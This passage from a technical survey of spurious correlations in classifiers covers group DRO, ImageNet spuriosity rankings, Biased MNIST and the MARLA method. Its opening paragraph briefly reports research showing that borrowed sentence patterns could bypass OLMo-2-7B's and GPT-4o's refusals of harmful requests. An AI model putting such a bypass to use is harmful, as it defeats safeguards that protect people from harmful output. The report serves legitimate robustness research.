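Tests on existing instruction data avoid the artificial code, and their results are mixed. When OLMo-2-7B judged the sentiment of short messages, its accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% if the instruction used a sentence pattern from another task. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 61% to 46%. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from 2025, fell from 84% to 81% on the second task. Shaib and colleagues also report that such patterns could bypass OLMo-2-7B's and GPT-4o's refusals of harmful requests. They recommend more varied sentence patterns within each subject, which is more specific than asking for more text. They measured the models' answers, so their results don't show which internal features carry the pattern.

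### Giving every group the same weight

Someone who already knows the spurious feature can balance the data. The simplest ways are to draw training images so that each group appears equally often, or to divide each image's loss by the size of its group. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would then count about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Pruning by difficulty also changes the balance, but it discards images.

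Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues mentioned earlier, adjusts the balance during training. Its goal is

minimise over w: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ), with the sum over the images in g

where n_g is the number of images in the group. Suppose the average losses on Waterbirds were 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.10 for waterbirds on water, 0.90 for landbirds on water and 1.40 for waterbirds on land. The average over all images would be only 0.11, because the two bad groups are so small. Group DRO would try to lower the 1.40.

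This change of goal often achieves little on its own. A large network can memorise every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, including the worst, and leaves both ordinary training and group DRO with little to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

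| Data and settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

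The same restrictions made ordinary training worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. A network that can't fit every image fails first on the rare ones under ordinary training, but on some of the common ones under group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than that of ordinary training.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the smallest group in Waterbirds lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant the engineer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight.

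These results all measure accuracy, and the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues suggests that much of the gain may not come from better features. Balancing also doesn't add variety to the data, as new photographs of the rare combinations would. The failure modes that Zhang and colleagues describe can help identify these combinations.

### Ranking ImageNet by its spurious cues

ImageNet has no group labels with which to balance the data, so *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended Singla and Feizi's procedure from 232 classes to all 1,000. This produced 5,000 links between a class and a feature. People judged 630 of these links, across 357 classes, to be spurious.

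Moayeri and colleagues then scored how strongly each image shows the spurious features of its class:

spuriosity = average over spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the feature's activation for the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation within the class. An otter in rippling water gets a high score, and an otter on land gets a low one. The score depends on the class because the same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another, as with one unit that responds to flowers, which is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Deleting this unit, as Kauffmann and colleagues deleted CLIP's text features, would improve classification of the butterflies but worsen it for the daisies.

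To measure bias, Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten test images of each class that scored highest for spurious cues and the ten that scored lowest. All 89 networks did worse without the cues, by roughly 10 to 30 points. The variance of this gap was 3.1 times as large between classes as between networks, and the networks tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. They conclude that a network's bias depends far more on its training data than on how it is trained.

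The results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. All the networks except the CLIP models were trained on ImageNet, so the study hardly varied the training data. It also tested every network on the same twenty images per class. If one of the low-scoring images happens to be very hard, most networks get it wrong, which makes the networks' gaps more alike and the classes look more different. Barsbey and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change how much a network relies on a shortcut.

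Kauffmann and colleagues also disagree, because they blame the learning method. Both sides may be right about the networks they studied. If a label is correlated with water in the training data, most methods will learn to use the water, but without labels the training task determines which parts of the picture matter. CLIP fits this explanation. It did unusually well on ImageNet pictures without the usual cues, yet it relied on writing in the pictures, which is useful for its training task.

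To reduce the bias, Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer, on the 100 lowest-scoring training images from each of the 357 classes. In five networks, the accuracy gap between high-scoring and low-scoring images shrank by 10 to 20 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not shrink the gap. The repair leaves all the features in place, including the one for rippling water.

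The ranking also included cases that balancing would not fix. In 15.7% of the 357 classes, networks did worse when the spurious cue was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on images that prominently showed the body of a car. Many of these images contain two objects, so "car" is a defensible answer.

### What if there are several biases, or hidden ones?

Researchers who use CelebA to study hair colour usually balance the groups by gender. Moayeri and colleagues found that some features important for hair colour responded to faces, and that the faces that activated them most appeared to share a skin colour. Balancing by gender would not remove this link between skin colour and hair colour.

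Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested such cases. They built Biased MNIST, in which each image has a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties, including the digit's colour, its position, the background colour and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of training images. In the test images, none of these properties predicts the digit. They also used GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, where nobody can list all the biases. The table gives accuracy averaged over groups, which is not comparable with worst-group accuracy.

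| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Weighting by group size | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

The methods in the second and third rows need group labels. They helped on CelebA, which has four groups, but made results worse on the other two datasets. The last two methods need no group labels, but neither was best on every dataset. Learning from Failure gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased second network gets wrong. Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores so that learning one feature is less likely to prevent the network from learning the others.

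When the group methods had labels for one property, they relied less on that property but still relied heavily on the six unlabelled ones. Labelling all seven did not help either. Ten digits and seven properties with ten values each allow 100 million combinations, so nearly every group would be empty or contain a single image, which the network can memorise. But the number of groups can't be the whole explanation, because on GQA, group DRO scored lower with 115 groups (10.8%) than with 133,328 (19.4%). With two groups, it scored 46.9%, slightly better than ordinary training.

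The network at first made little use of one of the seven properties, the digit's position, and Shrestha and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks have trouble representing it. When they added layers that supply the coordinates, the difference in accuracy between digits in their usual position and digits elsewhere rose from 2.2–8.7 percentage points to 11.1–25.6, depending on the method. The data were the same, so here the network's design determined whether a spurious feature became a shortcut.

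### A small correction to a fixed network

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, take up the problem of hidden groups. Their method, MARLA, starts with a network that has already been trained in the usual way, and uses extra labelled images that the network has not trained on. Each image gets a weight proportional to

exp(γ(1 − p))

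where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true label and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95.

MARLA then looks for the k directions in which the last hidden layer's activations vary most, using these weights. The columns of a matrix V are these directions, and training adjusts only a small matrix A in

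new scores = old scores + Aᵀ Vᵀ e(x)

where e(x) is the list of activations. For a network with 2,048 activations and two labels, a new last layer has 4,096 weights to learn, but MARLA with k = 5 has only 10. This limit on the number of directions, or rank, leaves less room for memorising the extra images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% with the limit and 82.0% when the whole last layer could change. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it was 75.3% and 56.4%.

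Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with many other methods without using group labels, even to choose the settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of them.

| Data | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Last layer retrained with balanced classes | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 76.3% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 69.6% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
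| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 60.4% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Just Train Twice does much worse here than in the results reported earlier, where its designers had used group labels to choose its settings. On CheXpert, balancing the classes alone achieves nearly all of the improvement, so the main problem there may be that some diagnoses are rare, not that the model relies on a shortcut.

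In another test, the experimenters knew one attribute and measured accuracy on groups defined partly by hidden attributes. The known attribute was the patient's race or gender in CheXpert, and whether a comment mentioned one particular group of people in CivilComments. Group DRO could use this attribute in training, while MARLA used it only to choose settings.

| Known attribute | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained with balanced classes | Group DRO | MARLA |
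|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, race | 41.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% | 73.4% |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments, Black | 48.0% | 62.8% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| CivilComments, LGBTQ | 48.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| CivilComments, Muslim | 48.0% | 61.5% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

This only partly answers Shrestha and colleagues. When some groups were hidden, Group DRO did not fall below ordinary training, although it had on Biased MNIST. But the hidden biases here may resemble the known one. If a network wrongly treats comments that mention Muslims as toxic, it may do the same with comments that mention gay people, and one correction could help with both. In Biased MNIST, the colour of a digit and the shapes around it have no such connection. On GRACE, a set of hospital records of heart patients, some methods did fail badly with partial knowledge. When age was the known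 attribute, ordinary training reached 91.1% on the worst group, Just Train Twice 86.4%, and a method meant to find features that work across all groups only 44.8%. MARLA reached 92.6%, but its standard deviation over three runs was 3.7 points, so it isn't clearly better than ordinary training.

Gourabathina and colleagues examined the directions that MARLA selects, using artificial data for which they knew the right ones. Each hidden group needed its own direction, and worst-group accuracy recovered only when k was at least the number of hidden groups. Choosing the directions without the weights did not help for any k, because the content of the majority samples accounted for most of the variance. The same problem occurred in the example where the two strongest components missed the bird.

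MARLA, like last-layer retraining, changes only how the network uses its existing features. Gourabathina and colleagues state that MARLA cannot recover a feature that is absent or poorly represented.
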